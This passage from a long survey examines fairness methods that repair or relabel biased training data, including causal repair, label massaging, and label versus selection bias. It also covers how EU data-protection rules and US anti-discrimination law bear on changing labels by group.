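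Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so Capuchin uses approximations and general-purpose solvers. In a test on the Adult data, with marital status as the inadmissible attribute, a partial repair removed almost 50% of the discrimination and lowered accuracy by only 1%. The discrimination remaining after repair generally favoured women.

Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, start from the same division of attributes but return to using a new label equation. They show that the fair distribution keeps the attributes' original joint distribution and changes only how the label depends on its causes, so that the label's probabilities no longer depend on S or on inadmissible attributes. CausalPre uses the permitted attributes most strongly related to the label instead of searching for the label's true causes. Estimating the joint distribution of many attributes directly would take too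 much data and memory, so it combines estimates for small overlapping groups of attributes. It then draws a new dataset from the resulting distribution.

On Census-KDD, a dataset of 196,130 people, this took less than two minutes, while a version of Capuchin did not finish within eight hours. Zheng and colleagues measured discrimination by comparing the groups' odds of a favourable prediction among people with the same admissible attributes. Discrimination fell by 77% for logistic regression, 69% for random forests and 59% for neural networks, while the AUC fell by less than 0.7%. They suggest that more powerful models pick up more of the accidental correlations left in the data.

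If program is the only permitted attribute, CausalPre gives everyone in a program that program's overall acceptance rate. Žliobaitė and colleagues rejected this target for local massaging because it turns part of the bias against women into a stricter standard for everyone in medicine. A classifier trained on the original records with only the permitted attributes would learn the same rates. But repairing the data lets an organisation release all the columns without having to control which ones people use.

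Dividing attributes into permitted and forbidden ones can also discard useful information. A zip code may reveal race, but it may also reveal that a town's only large factory is about to close, which matters to a lender. In *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026) try to recover the useful part with LatentPre. They assume that a hidden attribute, such as local economic conditions, influences both the label and some of the forbidden attributes but is unrelated to S. LatentPre alternates between estimating each person's hidden value and re-estimating the probabilities that depend on it. They then let the label depend on the hidden attribute, but not on the zip code itself.

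To test this, the researchers either reclassified useful attributes as forbidden or removed them. They did this to one attribute in Adult, one in COMPAS (a dataset of criminal defendants), and six in Census-KDD. The table gives the average changes after repair.

| Dataset | Discrimination, attributes forbidden | Utility, attributes forbidden | Discrimination, attributes missing | Utility, attributes missing |
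|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −80% | −0.2% | −75% | −0.4% |
| COMPAS | −46% | −0.5% | −50% | −0.3% |
| Census-KDD | −77% | −4.2% | −83% | −2.6% |

Zheng and colleagues also found that the estimated hidden attribute was almost unrelated to sex and race. This supports the claim that the attribute is not a proxy for S, but it cannot confirm that the attribute represents anything a lender should consider.

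### When the graph is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that nobody can be sure of the causal structure. Oneto and Chiappa warn that a wrong graph, or poor estimates of its probabilities, can make the measured unfairness inaccurate. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) notes that every causal fairness criterion in the literature assumes a known structure. The most common assumption that can't be tested with data is that no hidden factor influences two of the recorded attributes.

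In the first admissions example, the university ignores sex, but if the records did not include program, the 10-point gaps among people with similar scores would look like direct discrimination. With a threshold of 0.05, MData would promote 30 low-scoring and 20 high-scoring women, although the university had treated them fairly. Methods without a full graph would make the same mistake, because they too would compare people by test score alone. LatentPre's hidden attribute could not replace the missing program, because it must be unrelated to sex and program choice is related to it.

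Estimates for real data vary just as much. In the graph that Zhang, Wu and Wu learned from the Adult data, men's average lead within subgroups is only 0.4 points. In Berarducci and colleagues' first model of census income data, a direct effect accounts for about 16 points. The two analyses differ in which attributes they treat as causes of income and in how coarsely they group the values. A user would change far more labels under the second analysis.

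Sensitivity analysis can show how much a conclusion depends on such assumptions. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) examines predictors designed to give a person the same prediction they would have received with a different value of S. For each assumed strength of the hidden factors linking the variables, it calculates the worst unfairness those factors could cause. The predictors became less fair as the hidden factors grew stronger. But even with strong hidden factors, their fairness deteriorated less than that of ordinary predictors, whether those used all the attributes or all except S.

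This is a good argument against rejecting causal methods just because their graphs are imperfect. It is weaker support for changing labels, because the study tested predictors rather than repaired data. A hidden factor that makes a predictor slightly unfair could also lead MData to change the records of people nobody had mistreated.

The risk difference avoids part of the problem because it requires no graph. Fawkes and colleagues tested how fairness measures respond to faulty outcome labels, selectively drawn samples and an organisation's other policies, such as the interest rates a bank sets. Equality of acceptance rates was the most robust measure, while measures that depend on the true outcomes in more complicated ways were more fragile. A user can therefore measure the risk difference, which is the gap that massaging closes, more reliably than most other fairness measures.

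## Whether relabelling corrects wrong labels or creates them

A reliable measurement of the risk difference does not show whether any recorded label is wrong. Suppose an employer assesses 100 men and 100 women and accepts 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The gap is 20 points, so massaging promotes K = 0.20 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 10 women and demotes the same number of men.

### One table, several explanations

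The gap may come from label bias, where recorded labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. For example, 50 people of each sex may have deserved the job, but the employer rated every man slightly too high and every woman slightly too low. The employer then wrongly hired ten borderline men and wrongly rejected ten borderline women, so 90% of the recorded labels are correct. If the ranker puts those 20 people at the top of the two lists, massaging corrects every error.

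Alternatively, the employer may have judged everyone correctly, and 60 of these men and 40 of these women deserved the job. In that case, the same ten pairs of flips create 20 errors, and the labels' accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

Both cases have the same table of group by label and the same K. If the applicants' other attributes are also the same, the ranker gives the same scores and massaging flips the same labels. At least two other explanations fit the table, in which the employer treated one sex correctly and the other wrongly. The figures below assume that massaging finds the wrong labels wherever a list contains any.

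| Who deserved the job | Wrong labels before massaging | Wrong labels after massaging |
|---|---|---|
| 50 men and 50 women | 20 | 0 |
| 60 men and 60 women | 20 | 20 |
| 40 men and 40 women | 20 | 20 |
| 60 men and 40 women | 0 | 20 |

In the second row, massaging corrects the labels of ten women, leaves ten other women with wrong labels, and gives wrong labels to ten men who had correct ones. This closes the gap, but twenty labels are still wrong, and half of them are now men's.

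Even in the first row, whether massaging corrects the labels depends on the ranker. Each flip removes an error if the label was wrong and adds one if it was right, so massaging makes the labels more accurate only if more than half of the flipped labels were wrong. If the flips were random, only about one in six would correct an error, because only 10 of the 60 rejected women and 10 of the 60 accepted men have a wrong label. The number of errors would then rise from 20 to about 33.

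Kamiran and Calders score classifiers against the recorded labels because any alternative requires assumptions about who has the wrong label. By that standard, the massaged labels are 90% accurate in all four rows. The accuracy lost in reducing the risk difference is therefore agreement with the recorded labels, and it is a loss of true accuracy only if those labels are correct. In the first row, true accuracy is 100%, so the 90% score is too low. In the second and third rows, true accuracy is also 90%, but only because massaging corrects as many labels as it makes wrong.

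The last row, in which the records are right, describes the census income data, the dataset researchers have used most to test massaging. Discrimination may have lowered women's pay, but the records of that pay would still be right. Massaging changes 4,212 labels from true statements about income to false ones. Those changes can be defended only if the label should stand for something other than income, such as what a person would have earned with fair treatment.

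### When enforcing fairness improves accuracy

Researchers can measure accuracy on true labels if they start with labels they treat as true and add the bias themselves. In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan did this with simulated people and with the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. In their main tests, the true labels were unrelated to the sensitive attribute, so equal rates across groups were correct by assumption. They trained an ordinary classifier on the biased labels and compared it with three fairness methods, including reweighing but not massaging.

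The fairer classifiers sometimes scored worse than the ordinary one when tested against the biased labels, but they scored better against the true labels, and their lead grew as the researchers added more label bias. Equal true rates do not guarantee this result, since a classifier that guesses at random also accepts both groups equally often. The result still depends on assuming equal true rates. When Wick and colleagues kept the original difference between the groups in the COMPAS data, enforcing equal rates at first reduced accuracy and helped only after they had added a large amount of label bias.

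In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) assume that the best possible classifier accepts the same share of both groups and has the same error rate, η, in each, with its errors spread evenly. The favoured group's data are correct. In the deprived group, each person who deserves a favourable label has a probability ν of getting an unfavourable one instead. They prove that if ν is high, a learning algorithm that minimises errors on these data may reject the whole deprived group.

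Their remedy is a requirement called equal opportunity: the classifier must accept the same share of the people with favourable labels in each group. A classifier that rejected every woman with a favourable label would then have to reject every such man too, which would add many errors in the men's data. The best classifier satisfies the requirement even on the biased labels, because the bias strikes deserving women at random and so does not change the share of the remaining ones whom it accepts. If r is the deprived group's share of the population, the algorithm recovers the best classifier when

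(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

With r = 1/3 and η = 0.2, the left side is still 0.12 when 90% of deserving women have the wrong label. The result assumes unlimited data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends the result to any population in which the most accurate available classifier is fair and meets a robustness condition, as long as the bias stays within certain limits.

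Blum and Stangl reject equal acceptance rates, the requirement closest to massaging, with an argument that applies when records are missing. Suppose half of each group deserves a favourable label, the best classifier makes no errors, and half of the deserving women are missing from the data. That classifier accepts half of the men in the data but only a third of the women, so requiring equal rates would rule it out.

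Their model does not support their claim that equal rates fail in a similar way when labels are wrong and no records are missing. Wrong labels leave everyone's attributes unchanged, so the best classifier still accepts equal shares of both groups. Adding up the errors gives the same condition for recovery as with equal opportunity. Requiring equal rates is therefore a sound response to this kind of label bias.

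Massaging, however, imposes equal rates on a classifier and also fixes the common rate at the overall share of favourable labels, which is too low if the bias harmed women without helping men. In the employer example, it brings both sexes to 50%. Blum and Stangl's weighting scheme leaves the men's labels unchanged and counts each accepted woman 2.25 times, which brings women up to the men's 60%. A 60% rate for both sexes is correct only in the second of the table's four rows.

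Blum and Stangl's weighting recovers the best classifier when the data has wrong labels or missing records, but not always when it has both. Suppose 300 of 1,200 women deserve a favourable label, the same proportion as among men. Half of these 300 get the wrong label, and two-thirds of the other 900 women are missing from the data. The records then show 150 favourable labels among 600 women, or 25%, which is also the men's rate. The weights would change nothing, and massaging would change no labels (K = 0), although 150 are wrong.

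### Bias in people who try to be accurate

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume instead that whoever assigned the labels tried to be accurate. The true labels satisfy the chosen fairness requirement, and the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as possible for a given amount of bias. Their measure of closeness is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the requirement is equal rates, these assumptions imply that

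recorded odds = true odds × a constant for each group

Suppose the constant for women is 2/3. A woman with a true chance of 50% then has a recorded chance of 40%, and a woman with a true chance of 98% has a recorded chance of 97%. Like the bonus and penalty in the employer example, this bias mostly affects borderline people.

Jiang and Nachum prove that reweighting the training examples can correct such a bias without changing the labels. Training on the weighted data is equivalent to training on the true labels, but with a somewhat different mix of people. Their algorithm finds the weights by repeatedly training a classifier, measuring the remaining gap and adjusting the weights.

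They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images whose true labels are known. They relabelled a random 20% of the training images as "2". A classifier trained on these labels was 88.18% accurate on the true labels of the test images, compared with 97.85% for one trained on the true labels. Their weights raised the accuracy to 96.16%, while the better of two rival fairness methods reached 94.05%.

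This is encouraging, because random relabelling does not fit their theory, in which an image that is clearly a 7 would hardly ever be labelled "2". But the researchers knew that 2s should make up about 10% of the predictions, while an employer who doubts its past decisions does not know what share of each group deserved the job. On the census income data, closing the gap raised the error rate from 14.2% to 16.5%. Jiang and Nachum had only the recorded labels to measure errors against, so the increase cannot show whether the predictions moved towards or away from what people deserved.

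### Wrong labels or missing people

Missing records need different treatment from wrong labels. *How to be fair* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a fair world exists but that we see it only through biased data. Label bias changes some labels, with a probability that depends only on the person's group and true label. Selection bias leaves the labels correct but removes some people, with a probability that also depends only on group and label.

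An algorithm widely used in American health care shows label bias. It predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs, but hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. At any given risk score, Black patients were therefore sicker on average. Equalising the labels between groups would not be enough to correct this bias, because the right patients' labels have to change.

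A possible example of selection bias comes from the Netherlands, where the tax administration used a model to choose which recipients of childcare benefits to audit. The administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud, disproportionately affecting people without Dutch nationality. The training data relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch nationals for the same behaviour, the data could have contained too many fraudulent foreigners even if every label was correct.

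Favier and colleagues show that the data can sometimes rule out the possibility that random label changes made equal success rates look unequal. In one of their invented datasets, no man with only a bachelor's degree succeeds and every man with a doctorate does. Random changes to men's labels would have left exceptions in at least one of these groups, so the men's recorded success rate of 71% must be their true rate. The women's data are compatible only with a true rate between 27% and 41%, so under this kind of label bias the true rates cannot have been equal.

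More often, the data fit several explanations. In another of Favier and colleagues' datasets, 56% of men and 44% of women succeed, and the records are consistent with both groups having the same true success rate, anywhere from 33% to 67%. They conclude that the data alone cannot determine which passing score to use for each group. Their conditions also apply only when bias is unrelated to a person's other attributes. In the employer example, the bias affects borderline candidates, so the conditions could rule out a true explanation.

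Under selection bias, even the correct model can have a gap between its average predictions for women and men on the recorded data. Suppose half of 1,000 women have a degree. Women with a degree succeed 80% of the time and women without one 20%, so 50% succeed overall, the same as among 1,000 men. If a random half of the successful women are missing from the data, 750 women remain, and only 40% of them have a degree. A model that predicted every woman's true chance of success would average 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44% for these women and 50% for the men. Forcing the gap to zero on these data would make the model less accurate.

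Massaging has a more basic problem here, because there are no wrong labels to correct. In the records, 250 of the 750 women (33%) succeeded, so massaging would flip 72 pairs of labels and give all 144 people a false label.

Wick and colleagues found such overcorrection in an experiment that made successful members of the deprived group rarer in the training data but not in the test data. Reweighing and a method that penalised gaps during training both produced classifiers that favoured the deprived group. A third method measured the gap on a separate, unselected set of people without labels and kept the two acceptance rates almost equal. Someone who suspects selection bias could therefore collect attributes from a representative sample, even if finding out their true labels would cost too much.

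Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions*, tested massaging itself in this way. They took real datasets with little discrimination, treated them as fair, and added controlled amounts of label or selection bias. They compared massaging, reweighing and deletion of the sensitive attribute, and found that other characteristics of a dataset also influence how well each method works, so a user cannot choose a method from the type of bias alone.

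### A world where the sensitive attribute has no effect

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) sets a different standard for true labels. It measures performance in an imagined world, called FiND ("fictitious and normatively desired"), where S has no effect on the outcome, either directly or through other attributes. In this world, people keep their sex or race, but their debts, loan amounts and outcomes are what they would have been if S had made no difference.

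Nobody can observe such a world, so the researchers approximate it with two methods, fairadapt and warping, that preserve people's ranks. If a Black applicant has more debt than 30% of Black applicants, the methods replace that debt with the amount that would be more than 30% of comparable White applicants have. They adjust the outcome in a similar way. Both methods require a causal graph.

The researchers first simulated loan applications in the ordinary world and in the world without effects of S. They trained classifiers on ordinary data with an increasingly strict penalty for unequal predictions. As the penalty rose, performance fell on ordinary test data but rose on test data from the world without effects of S and on test data they had adapted with either method.

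They then trained classifiers on each kind of data, without a penalty, and tested each one on data of the same kind. They repeated this comparison with 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, using only race, age, gender, loan amount, loan purpose and debt ratio. Lenders had approved 67.9% of the White applicants and 48.6% of the Black applicants. The table gives the gap in predicted acceptance rates in percentage points and the AUC in percent.

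| Data for training and testing | Simulation: gap | Simulation: AUC | Mortgages: gap | Mortgages: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.5 | 88.7 | 19.1 | 71.6 |
| World without effects of S | 1.3 | 89.7 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Adapted with fairadapt | 1.8 | 88.6 | 1.1 | 71.2 |
| Adapted with warping | 1.8 | 89.3 | 0.6 | 71.3 |

The simulation supports the claim that the two methods can approximate the imagined world, because the researchers created that world and could compare the results with it. They also used the correct causal graph. The mortgage results are much weaker evidence. Adapting the test data removes most of the gap from the outcomes, so classifiers with a smaller gap will tend to fit the adapted outcomes better whether or not the adaptation is accurate. The outcome is also the lender's decision, so the results don't show whether the additional borrowers would have repaid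 their loans.

Whether to judge a classifier by an imagined world in which race has no effects is mainly a moral choice. Causal assumptions and data can help estimate what would happen in that world, but they cannot establish that a lender should act on the estimate. Suppose discrimination by employers has left a woman with low pay and high debt, and she would default on a loan. In the imagined world, she would earn more and repay it. These can both be true, and a lender that approves her loan because she would have repaid it in the imagined world will still lose money when she defaults.

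The researchers say that equal rates can be justified "if we presume" that all differences between groups come from historical discrimination and biased data collection. They also mention another version of the imagined world, in which some effects of S are acceptable and remain.

The imagined world can be constructed in more than one way. The researchers adapt the deprived group's data to match the favoured group's, but note that doing the reverse would remove the effect of S equally well. In the mortgage data, the first choice implies an approval rate of about 68% for everyone, and the second about 49%. Massaging would equalise the rates at 66.8%, the overall rate in the records, and no fact about the applicants determines which of the three rates is right.

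Sometimes a society chooses equal treatment even though it accepts that the records are correct. Kamiran and Calders mention car insurance in Europe, where men have more accidents. In 2011, the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge women less, without needing to find that the accident records were wrong.

### Measuring the harm and finding suspect labels

Wrong labels can do more damage than a shortage of data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested both on five tabular datasets and two of medical images. They removed some or all of the deprived group's training records, or changed some or all of its favourable training labels to unfavourable. They also varied how well the other attributes predicted the sensitive one. They left the test data unchanged.

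Underrepresentation led to less discrimination than researchers commonly assume. Label bias was more harmful, especially when other attributes revealed group membership, because a classifier can then learn to treat the groups differently without using S. The comparison is convincing for the bias that the experimenters added, but they call the test data "unbiased" only because they added none to them. If some original labels were already wrong, the experiment would not detect it.

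Ceccon and colleagues combine several measures into a "data bias profile" meant to warn users about underrepresentation, label bias and attributes that reveal group membership. They describe it as a proof of concept. The profile is practical because it requires no information from outside the dataset, but this also means that the employer's records would produce the same profile whether 20 labels were wrong or none. A high score for label bias is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that any labels are wrong.

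Label correction goes further and tries to identify the wrong labels. *GFLC* did better than Fair-OBNC on fraud data. It links each record to the records most similar to it, then strengthens links inside tightly connected clusters and weakens links between clusters. It chooses which labels to change using this network, a model's confidence in each label, and a preference for changes that bring the groups' rates closer together.

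Similar records help to identify an isolated mistake. If a woman was rejected and nearly everyone like her was accepted, her label is suspect. Similar records help much less when the bias affected everyone like her. Among the ten job applicants, all three women who applied for jobs in education were rejected, so comparing each woman with her closest neighbours would make her rejection look correct. The method may still change one of these labels because it favours equal acceptance rates, but that preference is an assumption about the groups and doesn't show that the particular woman was wrongly rejected.

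Flipping labels can also show how much one person's prediction depends on them. With 10,000 training records and ten changes, there are about 2.7 × 10³³ possible sets of flips, so *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* uses linear regression to rank the records. In linear regression, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

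Here yᵢ is the label of training record i, and zᵢ measures its influence on this person's prediction. The method combines this ranking with a second one, based on which training records activate the same units of the neural network as the person's own record. It then flips the highest-ranked labels one at a time, retraining the network after each flip, until the prediction changes or it reaches a set limit. A user can restrict the flips to labels that could plausibly be wrong, such as those of similar people in the same group.

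The researchers tested this on more than 1,100 people from seven datasets and report that changing only a small subset of the labels was enough to reverse a prediction. Someone who wants to challenge a decision therefore gets a short list of records to check. The list does not show that their labels are wrong, because flipping a few correct labels can also reverse a prediction. A rejected woman in the employer example would get the same list under all four explanations.

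### What could reveal the true labels

To find out which explanation is right, the employer needs information from outside the table. For example, assessors could re-examine the ten women and ten men whose labels massaging would flip, without knowing their sex or the original decision.

| Who deserved the job | Audit of the ten women | Audit of the ten men |
|---|---|---|
| 50 men and 50 women | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly accepted |
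| 60 men and 60 women | Wrongly rejected | Correctly accepted |
| 40 men and 40 women | Correctly rejected | Wrongly accepted |
| 60 men and 40 women | Correctly rejected | Correctly accepted |

Each explanation predicts a different result, so the audit would also show whether to promote women, demote men, do both or do neither. With real data the results would be mixed, but a sample can be enough to tell whether massaging makes the labels more accurate, which it does if more than half of the flips correct an error. If assessors find that 70 of 100 randomly chosen flips do so, the true share is probably between 61% and 79%, safely above half.

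Medical researchers have used a similar approach. *GFLC* describes work by Tjandra and Wiens (2023), who assume that a clinician can check a small subset of diagnoses against patients' charts. Their method learns from this subset how the errors arise and then trains on all the data. The checked cases should include both correct and wrong labels, since a model needs examples of each to learn what distinguishes them.

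An audit can itself be biased. Its assessors may share the original decision-makers' prejudices, and removing the name from a biased reference letter does not remove the bias. Experiments that send out identical résumés under different names avoid these problems. They can measure how differently employers treat groups on average, but they cannot identify which past applicants were wrongly rejected.

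Later outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan or how well a new employee works, can be better evidence, but they exist only for people who were accepted. An employer could learn from them that ten men it hired did not deserve their jobs, but not that ten women it rejected did. To learn about the rejected women, the employer would have to hire some of them, ideally choosing at random among borderline candidates.

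Outcomes can also contain label bias. Wick and colleagues point out that the COMPAS data cover reoffending within only two years and treat undetected crimes as if they never happened. If the police watch one group more closely, that group will appear to reoffend more often. Blum and Stangl cite evidence that arrest rates for some offences differ greatly between groups that commit them about equally often. In such cases, surveys of offending may be better than arrest data for judging whether it is reasonable to assume equal rates.

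Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) propose criteria, based on a causal graph, for deciding when such a substitute label is a biased measure of what one wants to know, and test them in simulations and on synthetic health insurance data. For the health care algorithm, one would ask what besides illness determines a patient's costs. If access to care affects costs and differs by race, more cost data will not correct the labels, but a direct measure of patients' health could.

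## Group data and the law on changing labels by group

Massaging uses each person's group to decide whose label to flip, even though the finished classifier can work without that information. The main legal difficulty in the European Union is getting permission to use group data, while in the United States it is whether changing labels by group is itself discrimination. No court or regulator in either place appears to have ruled on relabelled training data, so legal arguments about it rely on rules written for other purposes.

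Kamiran and Calders argue that the law requires some remedy, because using an ordinary classifier trained on discriminatory data is "simply illegal". They cite the US Equal Pay Act of 1963 as one example. American women earned 62% of what men earned in 1970 and 80% in 2004, so old salary records may reflect discrimination that an employer must not repeat. That prohibition is a reason to correct the classifier, but it does not establish that an employer may do so by changing labels according to sex.

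### Permission to use group data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, includes racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Massaging by sex therefore needs only an ordinary legal basis, while massaging by ethnicity also needs an exception. *Using Sensitive Data to Prevent Discrimination by Artificial Intelligence* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2023) argued that the GDPR's exceptions seldom apply. Consent, for instance, is doubtful when job applicants fear that refusing will count against them.

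Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act created an exception for providers (developers) of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, education and credit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. Providers may use special categories of personal data only as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and they must meet six conditions.

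| Condition | Consequence for massaging |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Four totals are enough to calculate K, but the promotion and demotion lists require each person's group |
| Limits on re-use, strong security and pseudonymisation | Little difficulty, since the method works with codes instead of names |
| Strict, documented control of access | Only authorised staff may see the group column |
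| No access for other parties | Releasing a repaired dataset with its ethnicity column would break this condition |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Testing the classifier again later may require collecting the data again |
| A written record of why the processing was strictly necessary | The user must explain why other data would not have worked |

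Deleting the sensitive attribute often leaves most of the gap in place. This redlining effect helps a user meet the first condition, but the user would still have to show that group data were necessary for the particular dataset.

The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary". The EU's data protection bodies objected in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council and the European Parliament both raised the standard to strict necessity. Article 4a also extends the permission to deployers (organisations that use an AI system) and to systems that are not high-risk, if the bias is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It creates no duty to look for bias in these added cases.

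The exception relies on a GDPR provision for matters of "substantial public interest", and the EDPB and EDPS stress that the GDPR's other conditions still apply in full, including the requirement that personal data be accurate for the purpose they serve. A false label of success may be defensible in a training file but would be much harder to defend in someone's personnel record, so the two records should be kept separate.

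Providers can already use Article 4a, although the high-risk duties it supports do not start until 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. A separate proposal would amend the GDPR. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that this proposal still had to go through the legislative process, and Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, expects further changes to how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board are also preparing joint guidelines that will cover bias detection, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*.

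### Whether a flipped label is an error

Even where the law permits the use of group data, it is unclear whether they may be used for massaging. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and take "appropriate measures" against it. The article neither requires nor forbids relabelling. Ceccon and colleagues complain that the rules leave the method "completely undefined", which creates legal risk for anyone trying to comply.

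Article 10 also requires data to be as free of errors as possible, and a recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* extends this to "the labels". Massaging accurate labels, such as those in the census income data, is hard to reconcile with that requirement. An employer has a better case for massaging labels that record biased hiring decisions. Article 10 requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. If the label is supposed to show who deserved the job, a wrongful rejection is an error, and changing that label makes the data more accurate.

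European equality law imposes separate limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that left room for each candidate's circumstances. If the classifier doesn't use the sensitive attribute, massaging gives no new applicant an automatic preference. Zhang, Wu and Wu added a step that randomly flips predictions by group to remove the remaining gap, and this is much closer to the rule in *Kalanke*.

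### Unequal treatment and unequal effect in the United States

American law distinguishes unequal treatment ("disparate treatment") from unequal effect ("disparate impact"). An employer that rejects a woman because she is a woman commits disparate treatment. An employer that gives everyone the same test may still be liable for disparate impact if the test excludes more women than men without good reason.

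*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) summarises how courts have assessed unequal effect under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. Workers must show that a specific practice caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can respond that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. The workers can still win if they show that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

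A classifier trained on massaged labels could be that alternative. The law on unequal effect therefore gives employers a reason to relabel, but relabelling may be risky under the law on unequal treatment.

An employer may not need equal rates to avoid a claim of unequal effect. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of unequal effect. In the earlier example, the employer accepted 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.67. Massaging flips ten pairs of labels to equalize the rates, but flipping five would bring them to 55% and 45%, a ratio of 0.82. The guidelines apply to actual selections, however, so the employer would also have to check the classifier's predictions.

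### Test scores, firefighters and credit

In the 1980s, the US Employment Service ranked job seekers' aptitude test scores within each racial or ethnic group, so two people with the same number of correct answers could get different scores. Congress ended this practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. For hiring or promotion, the act forbids adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

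If a classifier's score counts as an employment-related test, the ban rules out the separate passing scores that worked well in Kamiran and Calders' experiments. Randomly flipping predictions by group would probably violate the ban too. The methods that replace a Black applicant's values with those at the same rank among White applicants closely resemble the practice Congress banned, at least when used on new job applicants.

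Massaging is harder to classify. It alters past results, but not those of the people the employer is now assessing, and two new applicants with the same inputs get the same score. The ban would apply more clearly if an employer massaged the results of a current test and then used the new labels to choose among the candidates who took it.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the other main obstacle. New Haven gave promotion exams to 118 firefighters. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white, 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates passed. The city discarded the results because it feared a lawsuit over their unequal effect. Eighteen firefighters sued, and the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the city had treated them unequally because of race. Before taking such a step, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for unequal effect, and a statistical gap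 alone is not enough.

The Court also accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to all races. By that reasoning, massaging the data is easier to defend if it happens before anyone uses the classifier. Retraining a model in the middle of a hiring round, after seeing who would be selected, looks more like what New Haven did. The version of massaging for continuous data could create the same problem if it corrects each new batch of applicants.

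The regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to consider race, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, with limited exceptions. It is unclear whether this covers training a model on past loans. Outside mortgages, creditors also generally may not ask for an applicant's race or sex. A credit card company that wanted to massage its data by race would therefore often have to guess each person's race from their name and address, and it would flip some labels for people in the wrong group.

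American law, however, allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, but not to the disadvantage of applicants aged 62 or over. In the German credit data, younger applicants are the deprived group, so massaging changes some older applicants' labels from good to bad. A classifier trained on the result could break that rule if it still used age as an input.

### Arguments about relabelled training data

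Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, offers a general defence of considering race while building a model. She argues that many ways of doing so are not discrimination, so they need no special justification as affirmative action. If an employer replaces a biased model with a better one, nobody loses anything they were entitled to. The argument fits massaging well when the recorded labels are wrong. The men whose labels massaging changes keep the jobs they got, unlike the firefighters in *Ricci*, who had studied for a particular exam and lost their chance of promotion.

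Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, read *Ricci* more cautiously and considered it safer to design fairness into a system than to correct its results later. Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that the law also allows an employer to audit a model and revise it for future use. On either view, massaging before deployment is safer than changing decisions about identified applicants.

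Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) argue in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* that a classifier can treat people unequally even if it does not receive S. If other attributes reveal group membership, a method that uses S during training can teach the classifier to favour attributes common in the deprived group. In their hiring example, a classifier trained this way uses hair length, which is irrelevant to the job, and so helps some men with long hair and harms some women with short hair.

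The same effect occurs at the unbiased university. With the better ranker, massaging raises the share of medicine applicants with a favourable label from 20% to 23.6% and lowers the share for computer science from 40% to 36.4%. A classifier that accepted applicants at these rates without access to sex would improve the chances of men applying to medicine and reduce those of women applying to computer science. Lipton and colleagues conclude that using S openly is preferable, though the 1991 ban may forbid this in American employment.

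A court could also look at the purpose of a neutral rule. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that such a rule is intentional discrimination if a government adopts it because of its harmful effect on a group, not merely in spite of that effect. Massaging keeps the number of favourable labels fixed, so it cannot promote women without demoting men. A user of massaging could answer that the purpose is to remove an unfair advantage, but would need evidence that men had one.

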